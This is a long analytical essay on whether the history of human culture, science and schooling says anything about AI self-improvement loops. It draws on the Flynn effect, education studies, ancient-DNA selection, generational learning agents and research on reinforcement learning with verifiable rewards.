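Pope places Soares in the first row and himself in the last. He argues that evolution was wasting so much learning that a jump was more or less bound to follow once people could pass some of it on. Mowshowitz agreed that an inevitable jump would be no evidence about AI, but he didn't think this one was entirely inevitable. Kulveit's doubts also fit one of the middle rows, because they make Pope's explanation less certain. In those rows, the human case is weak evidence, not the "no evidence" of Pope's title.

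### The loop that Pope does expect

Pope describes two other ways AI progress could become very fast. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. The first has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from people writing its code to AI agents writing and editing entire files. Pope expected either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than anything before it.

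Mowshowitz thought both routes resembled human culture more closely than Pope allowed. He compared AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and AI systems that look for useful data to parents and teachers preparing lessons. He also asked why progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if many copies of a human-level researcher could work at machine speed. The answer depends on how quickly those copies could run experiments and train new models, and human history provides little evidence about that.

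In the same exchange, Pope set out how a model could improve on its own output:

1. Train a model on a collection of data. It can then produce work of roughly the same range of quality as the data.
2. Generate many pieces of work and use some test to pick out the good ones. The test might be another model, a human judge, or a program that runs the model's code and scores the result.
3. Train a new model on the selected work.
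4. Repeat the process with the new model.

This is a search-and-distill loop, and Pope expects it to keep working as long as the test can be used to identify better work. He thinks that in most subjects the scores will eventually stop reflecting real quality. Board games are an extreme exception, because the rules always determine who won, and mathematical proofs are another. He says the world would look extremely different if we had an easy and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better. Mowshowitz adds that each new model will inherit any flaws in the test, so the outcome depends on whether a better model can help build a better test.

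Pope also expects a limit to how much an AI system can improve by refining the data it already has. To become competent in a new field, it will probably need new data from that field, just as scientific theory can advance only so far without experiments. So he uses science as a guide to AI, although he rejects evolution as one. He also draws lessons from the brain, for example that there must be designs that need much less data than current models, because people learn from far less text than GPT-4 did.

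Pope's argument therefore weakens the human precedent less than its title suggests. It gives a reason not to expect an AI jump as large as the one from genetic evolution to culture. The argument from science instead compares what study does for a student with what training does for a model. A critic could accept everything Pope says about evolution and still believe that an AI loop will only ever add knowledge.

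### Ord's case for a loop that improves the learner

Ord bases his argument on AlphaGo Zero and hardly relies on human history. His essay for Forethought applies its search-and-distill loop to language models. In his example, GPT-4o would be the starting model, and long reasoning like that of OpenAI's o1 would replace AlphaGo Zero's search.

In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined producing a new model about every hour. He compared a model's initial training to sending an employee through school and university, and long reasoning to giving that employee more time to write a report. If we extend the comparison, distillation would make the employee's first drafts more like the old finished reports, and with extra time the employee could then write even better ones.

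Ord's argument here conflicts with premise 3, that distillation raises a mind's starting point without improving the mind. He thought that a language model trained in this way "could credibly learn to improve its own general intelligence", and that this would arguably count as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems work on improving their own abilities. The approach is also financially attractive, because a company that sells long reasoning pays for it with every answer, whereas the cost of long reasoning during training doesn't rise with the number of users.

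But this kind of training requires a way to identify which of the model's answers are good. Mathematics and programming are the easiest cases, because a computer can check a proof or run the code. For essays, Ord suggested generating many of them, editing each one several times, and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and a lack of detectable errors. This relies on a judge whose standards are at least as good as the writer's. For some tasks, such as writing emails that persuade a regulator, there may be no practical way to get enough feedback, because nobody can send the regulator 10,000 emails to test which ones work.

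In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord put the chance that the method would work exactly as he described it below 50%, and suggested that it might be 10%. He thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would work. He recalled that AlphaGo Zero improved for more than a thousand steps before it stalled, but a language model might stall on the first. Even in another board game, the process might have stalled before it reached human level.

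Ord also worried that the gains would be narrow. DeepMind built a system that could learn about 50 Atari games, but it had to train a separate player for each one, and getting good at one game generally didn't help with the others. People who win programming contests tend to be good at many other kinds of thinking, but Ord was unsure whether the same would hold for AI systems. If it doesn't, a loop could produce a system that is superb at programming without making it more capable in general.

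### Ord's later view

By 2026 Ord had identified more reasons why such a process might slow down. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview recorded that July. Ord thought self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, although he still found one credible. He noted that recent leaps in AI had been concentrated in tasks whose answers a computer can check. An AI system would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one profitably by the same method.

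He also distinguished intelligence from the ability to do a job. A system with more raw intelligence than any human might still resemble an exceptionally bright graduate, with no practical experience and no relationships at work. Copies of the system could pool what they had learned, but none could have experience of events that hadn't happened yet. He thought such a system could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become competent at a senior level, depending on the job. So even if a loop did produce a better mind, that mind could still need a lot of time and experience to learn a job.

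Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also by Ord, adds a mathematical limit. Its main quantity is the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Ord illustrates its importance with an old model by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

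2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and speed becomes infinite. If each trip around the loop must take at least three months, the time per doubling stops falling after the fourth doubling. Speed then grows 16-fold every year but never becomes infinite. A search-and-distill loop would have such a minimum because each round needs time for both search and training.

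The gains from each round must also not shrink too quickly. If the first round adds 1 unit of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total will never exceed 2 units. If the rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, although it takes 83 rounds to reach 5. The two series look similar at the start, so Ord warns that we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way, unless we already have good reason to assume a particular pattern of growth.

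### If the learner cannot grow

Human brains could not add more neurons every few years, so the fairest comparison is with an AI model of fixed size. Pope's account implies that such a model could keep improving for a while as its data got better. It would stop when better work no longer scored higher on the test or when the model could learn no more. The jump from evolution to culture gives no reason to expect a sudden leap along the way.

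Ord sees a fixed model size as a more direct threat. If each round of distillation needs a larger model, as he warned it might in his Forethought essay, a model of fixed size would stall early. If not, the model could still improve a lot, but its total gains must have a limit because a fixed number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can only store so much.

Each new version of AlphaGo Zero was the old network with more training. It started without studying any human games and eventually played at about a professional's level, even without search. In one narrow field, distillation greatly improved what a learner could do on its own without making it bigger. This is a problem for premise 3 as a claim about every possible learner, unless we count everything the network learned as knowledge and none of it as better thinking. The network also stalled even though the rules of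 Go provide a perfect test of who has won, so a reliable test was not enough to keep the loop going.

Ord's 2026 paper discusses a case closer to human history, in which a developer leaves a model unchanged and has it repeatedly redesign its own *scaffold*, the surrounding software that gives it instructions and tools. According to the Forethought paper, this should bring some improvement but is very unlikely to take off unless the model itself also changes. People have similarly improved a scaffold of notation, books, instruments and universities while their brains have changed little. Their progress has lasted for centuries, but their numbers also grew and they kept collecting new data, whereas Ord's example changes only the scaffold. Human history seems a fairly good guide to AI systems that improve only their notes, tools and organisation, but it is a much less reliable guide to a loop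 that retrains the model in every round.

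## Has the individual human mind improved?

Ord's comparison with a scaffold assumes, like premise 2 of the argument, that science has left individual minds much as they were. Whether that is true depends on which part of a mind we look at. To multiply 47 by 36 in your head, you need to know facts, such as 7 × 6 = 42, and a method, such as multiplying by 30 and by 6 separately and adding the results. You also need to hold the first result, 1,410, in mind while you work out the second, 282, an ability that depends partly on the brain you were born with.

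People today clearly know more facts than people did in 1600. It is harder to say whether they have better thinking skills or better brains, and whether better skills would count as better minds.

### A century of rising test scores

Standardised intelligence tests date from the early twentieth century, so they cover only the last part of the history of science. Test makers give each test to a large sample of people and set the average score at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. They periodically reset the average to 100 using a new sample, which hides any change in performance. Researchers can still measure the change by giving the same people an old version and a new one. If a group averages 100 on the new version and 106 on a version 20 years older, scores have risen by about 6 points in 20 years. Researchers can also give one unchanged test to successive generations.

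Both methods show a large rise, known as the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants. Between 1909 and 2013, overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 30 points in total.

This was not simply because people knew more. *Crystallised* tests measure knowledge, for example by asking for the capital of a country. *Fluid* tests measure reasoning that needs little prior knowledge, such as finding the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallised scores by only 0.21. Neither rise was steady:

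| Fluid tests | Points a year | Crystallised tests | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

If we took the 30-point rise at face value, an average person from 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, which clinicians commonly treat as a sign of intellectual disability. The average adult of 1909 was plainly not disabled, so people's general thinking ability can't have improved by anything like that much. But the rise is too large to dismiss, and it resembles a rise in factual knowledge least of all.

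### Why scores rose

Longer schooling is an obvious possible explanation for the gains. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger fluid gains among adults than among children, as we would expect if people were staying in school longer. They concluded that education had certainly contributed but could not explain the large fluid gains. Television and computers can't be the whole explanation either, because scores rose fastest before most people had them. In rural Kenya, where few people had much access to either, scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998.

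Some of the rise came from changes in how people take tests. People have become more willing to guess at hard multiple-choice questions, and someone who guesses will usually outscore an equally able person who leaves them blank. But scores were rising before multiple-choice tests became common, and they also rose on knowledge tests that leave little room for guessing.

Other proposed causes would have changed the brain itself without changing people's genes. Malnourished children do worse on fluid tests in particular, and diets improved over the century. Lead damages children's brains, and by one estimate, restrictions on leaded petrol and paint produced 4–5 points of the American gains since the 1970s.

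Prenatal diet and lead exposure blur the line between the brain a person is born with and what culture adds. A mother's diet affects her child's brain before birth, and governments restricted lead because researchers had found that it harms children's brains. So science has probably improved some people's brains, but by reducing their exposure to a poison rather than by teaching them anything.

### When scores fell

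In several countries, the rise has since stopped or reversed. The best evidence about why comes from Norway, where the armed forces tested conscripts for decades. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose at first, then fell among men born after 1975.

One explanation for such a fall is that people with lower scores were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Suppose men born in 1985 score 2 points lower on average than men born in 1978. If the cause is a change in which families have children, brothers born in those two years should differ by less, since they have the same parents. But both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers. In their summary of the work, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) wrote that this rules out genetic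 explanations. It doesn't identify the cause, which they left for future research.

*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, describes possible explanations for the decline in Norwegian test scores. The decline began in the mid-1990s, when men born after 1975 were reaching military age, and was sharp in arithmetic and vocabulary. One group of researchers blamed calculators and similar tools, along with vocabulary tests full of outdated words. Another study attributed the changes largely to the tests themselves and to people specialising in different skills.

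If calculators are part of the reason, the men's brains need not have been any worse, because they had stopped practising a skill that a machine could do for them. This explanation works less well for reasoning with shapes. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) found a decline in this kind of reasoning among German secondary school students. "Measurement-invariant" means that the test measured the same thing in each year, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the decline. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a synthesis that found falling scores in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas.

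Since scores can fall from one brother to the next, they do not measure something fixed at birth. The reversals also make it harder to believe that thinking skills, once gained, are kept. Each generation has to learn mental arithmetic again, whereas a theorem stays in the library even if nobody practises it.

### Whether general ability rose

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, or general ability. A test's *g-loading* measures how closely its scores follow g. Suppose one test has a loading of 0.8 and another 0.4. If g rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, average scores should rise by 0.4 standard deviations on the first test and 0.2 on the second. If the second test shows the larger rise, people must have improved at something specific to it.

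Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on the tests they took to be less closely related to g. They assumed from earlier research that crystallised tests have the highest g loadings and fluid tests the lowest, and didn't measure each test's loading themselves.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, estimated the loadings directly. They used records of 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, whom researchers had tested repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and used three versions of the same children's intelligence test. Giangrande and colleagues first modelled the gains as a rise in g, then checked whether scores on any of the 11 subtests had risen more or less than the subtest's loading implied. Scores on practical subtests, such as arranging blocks to match a pattern, had risen more than expected, while scores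 on verbal subtests had risen less.

Some psychologists call gains of this kind "hollow" because they think people got better at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. Others expect uneven gains even if general ability did rise, because people in better conditions can specialise more. In the Louisville data, the pattern of uneven gains depends on the comparison. Giangrande and colleagues found that the practical subtests as a group gained most when they compared versions of the test, but that the verbal subtests gained slightly more when they compared children born in different years.

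*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that the correlations between tests weakened as scores rose in the general Austrian population between 2005 and 2018. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports gains on 11 of 12 subtests among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016, but no weakening of the correlations. These pilots and controllers may not be a good guide to other people, because the air force selects them strictly and they score above average on all the tests.

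A more basic problem with this method is that if everyone scored 10 points higher on every test, the correlations between tests would stay exactly the same. Stable correlations are therefore compatible with a large rise in general ability or with none. Giangrande and colleagues similarly point out that correlations depend on several things besides the average level of g. The subtest results are more informative. They suggest that a rise in g alone can't explain the Flynn effect, but they don't rule out that g rose somewhat.

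### What a year of school does

Studies of schooling bear more directly on the argument than the Flynn effect does, because teaching is how people distill research for one another. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because able children stay in school longer rather than because schooling raises scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people in total. Each study used one of three methods to separate the two explanations.

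| Who the studies compared | Points for each extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar scores in childhood who went on to get different amounts of education | 1.2 | The childhood test removes only part of the earlier difference in ability |
| People just before and after a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 2.1 | The result applies mainly to those who would otherwise have left early |
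| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | Nobody had tested whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

A Norwegian reform illustrates the middle row. In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men schooled under the old and new rules, using the test they all took for military service. Each extra year of school raised scores by about 3.7 points.

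Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the IQ gains from schooling add up from one year to the next, and they thought the gains might level off. If the gains did add up, at 2 points a year, 12 years of school would add 24 points, which is most of the Flynn effect.

Schooling also raised scores on tests of things schools don't teach. In the studies of starting dates, an extra year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests. In the studies of compulsory schooling, fluid scores rose by about 2.3 points for each extra year. This is some evidence that school does more than add facts.

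It is still unclear whether school raises general ability (g) or a collection of separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell, because most of the studies reported scores on individual tests and did not estimate g. An earlier paper by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), compared the two possibilities directly, using data on 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. Education was associated with higher scores on particular tests, and the pattern fitted separate improvements in those skills better than an improvement in g. However, this was only one sample, and the participants had left school decades earlier.

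### Thinking tools and cognitive gadgets

Some researchers think that learned skills are much of what makes human thinking distinctive. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls these skills *cognitive gadgets* in her 2018 book of that name. Heyes argues that, through contact with other people, children build specialised mental mechanisms for imitation, language and working out what others are thinking, much as they learn to read. Many evolutionary psychologists believe that people inherit these mechanisms. Heyes thinks genes supply a more modest starting kit, including a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general abilities to learn and remember. She argues that culture supplies both facts and ways of thinking, which she compares to grain and the mill that grinds it.

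Reading is Heyes's clearest case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection is very unlikely to have produced an inherited mechanism for it. Yet a practised reader recognises words at a glance and can't easily look at one without reading it. Her claims about language and imitation are much more controversial, but if reading alone is a mental mechanism that people learn, culture has changed how individuals think.

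Henrich and Muthukrishna make a similar claim about what they call "thinking tools", which include counting systems, fractions, and ideas about what is good evidence, such as whether you can learn anything about the world from a dream. They argue that these tools make individuals smarter, meaning better able to deal with their own society and surroundings. This is a narrow claim, because someone who is smart by this standard in a city full of forms and timetables might be helpless in the Arctic, and vice versa.

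Abstract classification may be another such tool. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn discusses a test question about what dogs and rabbits have in common, for which the full-mark answer is that both are mammals. Flynn thought an American in 1900 would have been more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Such a person knew plenty about both animals but had less practice sorting things into abstract categories. Flynn believed people had gradually picked up this habit from science and schooling, and that it explained much of the rise in scores. If he was right, part of the Flynn effect is a product of science's search-and-distill loop.

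Even a supposedly culture-free question can depend on a tool of this kind. For example, a person must have learned written numerals to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on paper.

### An abacus in the head

Mental abacus is a good example of a thinking tool because we can follow each step. On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for one digit. It has one bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one below it. To add 38 to 47:

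1. Set 47. The tens column has its four lower beads in use. The units column has its upper bead and two lower beads in use.
2. Add 3 to the tens column. No lower beads are left, so bring in the upper bead and take away two lower ones, since 3 = 5 − 2. The tens column now shows 7.
3. Add 8 to the units column. There isn't room, so add one bead to the tens column and take two from the units, since 8 = 10 − 2. The columns now show 8 and 5.
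4. Read off the answer, 85.

An abacus user doesn't need to remember that 7 + 8 = 15, because a few rules about fives and tens cover every case and the beads show the running total. With enough practice, people can move the beads of an imagined abacus instead. Experts can add long columns of figures this way faster than most people could type them into a calculator.

Experts at mental abacus can do calculations in their heads that almost nobody else can, without having been born with better brains. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), Barner, Alvarez and colleagues followed 204 primary school children for three years, after randomly assigning some of them to learn mental abacus. Those children became better at arithmetic than the others, but did no better on tests of basic capacities such as *working memory*, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.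 Children who started with good spatial working memory benefited more from the method.

This supports a common reply to Heyes and to Henrich and Muthukrishna, which is that a taught method improves performance where it applies but doesn't change general ability. An abacus user who can add ten numbers in a few seconds is no better at planning an experiment. On this view, a modern education gives people many separate methods without giving them better minds.

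It matters how widely each tool applies, though. Mental abacus is useful only for arithmetic, but algebra helps with problems in almost every science, and so does the idea of changing one condition while keeping the others the same. Someone with enough of these broader tools can solve a wide range of problems they otherwise couldn't, even if their working memory hasn't changed. By Bostrom's definition, which depends on the tasks a mind can do, that looks very much like an improvement in quality.

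The earlier test of cognitive quality compares people with the same schooling, so it leaves out anything that teaching has improved and gives the opposite result.

### Genetic change in the last 10,000 years

The largest study of whether the inborn brain has stayed the same is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed DNA from the skeletons of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and neighbouring parts of the Near East, along with DNA from 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each genetic variant had become steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and mixing between populations would explain.

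Most variants that affect mental traits have tiny effects, so Akbari and colleagues also studied many at once using *polygenic scores*, which add up a person's variants, each weighted by its link with a trait today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose too.

A rise of one standard deviation in a polygenic score predicts a rise of less than one standard deviation in the trait. If the score accounted for 5% of the variance in test results (an illustrative figure), a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a gain of 0.74 × √0.05, or about 0.17 standard deviations, in test results. That is about 2.5 IQ points, the amount the Flynn effect added every nine years. Variants missing from the score may also have changed, so the full genetic effect could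 be considerably larger.

It is also uncertain what natural selection was favouring. Intelligence tests and schooling did not exist for nearly all of this period, and Akbari and colleagues warn against assuming that selection acted on the abilities that test scores and years of schooling now measure. Many variants linked to higher test scores today are also linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no matching trend for brain volume, and they could not tell whether the rise in the schooling score came from variants linked to cognitive skills or to other things that keep people in education.

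Past migrations could also produce a false trend like this if the method did not fully correct for them. Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result with weights from studies in East Asia, where the history of migration was different, and found the same trend. Weights from comparisons within families, which avoid the problem, gave a weaker result in the same direction. The ancient DNA all comes from one part of the world, so we don't know whether the same trend occurred elsewhere.

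Nearly all of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend was close to zero. In Iceland, the schooling score has fallen over the last century. So the inborn brain may well have changed since people began to farm, but this evidence shows no sign that it improved during the centuries of modern science.

### What is left of premise 2

If learned methods count as part of a mind's quality, premise 2 is false. Science and schooling gave people algebra, abstract classification and many other ways of thinking. A year of school raises scores even on tests of reasoning that schools don't teach directly. In that sense the human loop improved its learners, so it can't be used to show that AI loops won't improve theirs.

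If only the inborn brain counts, premise 2 is probably true for the period of modern science, but premise 3 no longer follows. A textbook changes what a student can do but not the genes the student passes on, so we can't judge whether teaching improves minds by looking at the inborn brain.

The argument is easier to defend if quality means the general ability of adults. Teaching could have raised that, so it would be informative if it hadn't. The mental abacus trial and the study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary both suggest that people can gain a lot of skill without gaining much general ability. The Flynn effect is harder to interpret, and there are no intelligence test scores from Newton's time. This version of premise 2 may be right. If so, it is a finding about how teaching affects human brains, and it is some evidence for premise 3 only to the extent that other learners respond to training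 in the same way.

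## Does training on search results change an AI system more than study changes a person?

Study and training are alike in that study changes the connections between a person's brain cells and training changes a model's parameters. People and models differ more in how long they last, how fast they learn, and what others can do with them once they have learned something. These differences matter to the argument only where they remove a limit that has held people back.

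### Which human limits AI training loosens

The simulated people in Mesoudi's model stopped making progress because each had only one lifetime to learn. An AI system's parameters do not wear out, and a developer can keep training it for as long as that helps. This loosens the limit set by lifespan, but only partly, because neural networks that train for a long time can get stuck in what they learned early on, a problem known as *primacy bias*.

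A bigger difference is how fast models take in text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. A model trained on ten trillion words, a realistic amount today, takes in about 4,500 times as much. Models need far more text than people to learn the same thing, which offsets part of this advantage, but the rest should still greatly reduce the burden of knowledge. In Mesoudi's simulation with a limit of 198 ideas, reducing the effort of copying an idea from 5 units to 0.01 would raise the limit to 99,000, though someone would still have to discover all those ideas.

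Models also cover more fields than a person can. One model can read everything that the developers of the microprocessor had read between them, so limited reading time puts much less pressure on it to specialise. Reading widely doesn't guarantee that a model can combine what it knows.

A trained model can be copied, whereas each person has to be educated separately. If it takes 25 years to educate a mathematician, it takes 25,000 years of study to educate a thousand. A developer with one trained model can have a thousand as soon as there are enough computers to run them. But if the developer changes the model's design, the old parameters usually no longer fit, and the new model has to learn from data or from the old model's answers.

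A person can hold only so much knowledge. The same is true of a model of fixed size, but developers can raise the limit by adding parameters if they can pay for them.

All of this makes it easier to learn and keep what someone has already found. It leaves open whether training on the results of one search makes a learner better at the next search.

### Generations of artificial learners

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial learners could build on one another's discoveries. Their agents were small neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning* (RL), or trial and error with a numerical reward. New agents shared their surroundings with agents of the previous generation and could watch them, but received no reward for copying them. The chance of seeing a predecessor fell steadily from 100% to zero as the new agent learned, so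 by the end it had to manage alone.

There were three tasks, each with something hidden that an agent could discover by exploring or by watching:

- In Memory Sequence, the agent guesses the digits of a random sequence one at a time, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for a mistake.
- In Goal Sequence, it moves around a seven-by-seven grid and has to reach three kinds of goal in the right order, seeing only the nine squares in front of it.
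- In Travelling Salesperson, it has to visit every city by a short route without knowing where all the cities are.

Cook and colleagues ran each task with two kinds of generation. In the first, *in-context* learning, the agent's parameters stay fixed and it keeps what it learns in a temporary state, a little like a person remembering what has happened so far in a game. A lifetime is a few attempts at a sequence, grid or map that is new to the agent. In the second, *in-weights* learning, a lifetime is a whole training run, and the agent stores what it learns in its parameters. Every new agent starts with random parameters, so it can learn from earlier agents only by watching them. The hidden sequence (or the salesperson's map) stays the same across generations. Cook and colleagues compare in-context learning to accumulating knowledge and in-weights learning to accumulating skill.

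The in-context agents first had to learn how to learn from others. They practised alongside an "oracle", a program that could see the hidden information but made deliberate mistakes. On Memory Sequence, agents that had practised with a very accurate oracle were worse at accumulating knowledge later, apparently because they relied on copying and had not learned to explore. A very inaccurate oracle didn't work well either, because agents had little to gain from watching it. The best oracles for Goal Sequence were more accurate than those for Memory Sequence, but still imperfect.

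The main comparison was with a single agent that learned for as long as several generations combined. For example, each generation in the in-weights version of Memory Sequence trained for 100,000 steps, so a single agent matched to five generations trained for 500,000.

| Task | In-context generations | In-weights generations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Beat the single lifetime, and even the oracles they had practised with | After one round of accumulation, beat a lifetime of five generations |
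| Goal Sequence | Beat the single lifetime, but did slightly worse once left alone | Beat a lifetime of four generations |
| Travelling Salesperson | Kept improving well beyond a short lifetime | Beat a lifetime of five generations after two, then improved little |

The comparison is less even than it sounds. In the in-context travelling salesperson task, the agent with the long lifetime failed to learn much, so Cook and colleagues could compare only against the agent with the short lifetime. Each generation also had between three and eight agents learning in parallel, which adds search that a comparison based on the length of one agent's life may not account for.

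Some of the benefit also came from starting afresh. Cook and colleagues think the long-lived agents suffered from primacy bias, settling too early on a poor way of doing the task. To test this, they periodically reset the last two layers of the network. Resetting alone helped, and combining it with accumulation helped more than either did separately. A newcomer who can watch an expert but doesn't have the expert's old habits may therefore go further than the expert would have with more time.

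In one respect, the in-weights agents are more like human scientists than AlphaGo Zero is, because AlphaGo Zero's network kept its parameters from one round to the next. The agents started untrained, with the same design as their ancestors, and became more capable than them because they had better behaviour to watch. But the experiments don't show that later agents were better at learning. The in-weights agents practised and were tested on one fixed sequence or map, so they could improve without getting better at learning a different one. In the in-context version, the parameters that determine how well an agent learns were the same in every generation.

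Later experiments have used language models, which can pass on advice in words. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a video game for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent. This continued for ten generations in each of ten games. Performance improved in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though in two games some generations did worse than their predecessors. In one case, a message could describe only one of two good strategies, which may have discouraged later agents from trying the other.

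*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that strong models can invent languages and pass them on to weaker models that could not have constructed them. Similarly, students can learn Euler's solution of the Basel problem, which most of them could not have found themselves.

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a full search-and-distill loop for a group of language models. The agents independently attempt problems near the limit of their ability, the best answers go into a shared memory, and each agent then trains on that memory by making small changes to its own parameters. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on Cook and colleagues' work in another way, by training models in conversations between a student and a teacher, which is closer to training the ability to learn.

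### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers have much more evidence about what happens when a language model trains on its own successes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were right. This is a small search-and-distill loop in which the repeated attempts are the search.

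This kind of training raises scores a lot, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether it gives models any new abilities. They compared models before and after training with a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

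pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A on 2% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 60% of attempts and never solves B. The average scores are:

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 50% |

The trained model is 20 times as good with one attempt but clearly worse with a hundred. Most people would want to use it, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

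Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter model did about 9% better before training than after it when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a school mathematics competition, the original model (the *base model*) could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities still limited those of trained models.

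If this is right in general, it is a stronger limit than premise 3. Such training would not even raise the model's starting point the way a textbook raises a person's, because the model would learn to do only things it could already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. So distillation can add abilities that the teacher has and the student lacks. In a search-and-distill loop, the teacher is the model itself with search added, and training typically uses only eight or sixteen attempts per problem. This makes it a much weaker teacher than AlphaGo Zero's more extensive search, which took its network far beyond its starting point.

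### Are the comparisons fair?

One objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, the competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

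Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 elementary problems that it rarely solved, and on five of six AIME problems, though six is a very small sample. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but they used another AI model as the judge and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' success on hard problems, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

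Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate on that problem is probably about 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. In their experiment, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of problems became unsolvable.

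Some of those gains could be chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time, so failing them all doesn't show that it can't solve the problem. A second experiment is more convincing, because Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 still rose above the base model's on two hard sets of problems. The model had no successes to learn from, but it could learn to avoid its usual mistakes, which made other answers more likely. The researchers tested only models with about 7 billion parameters.

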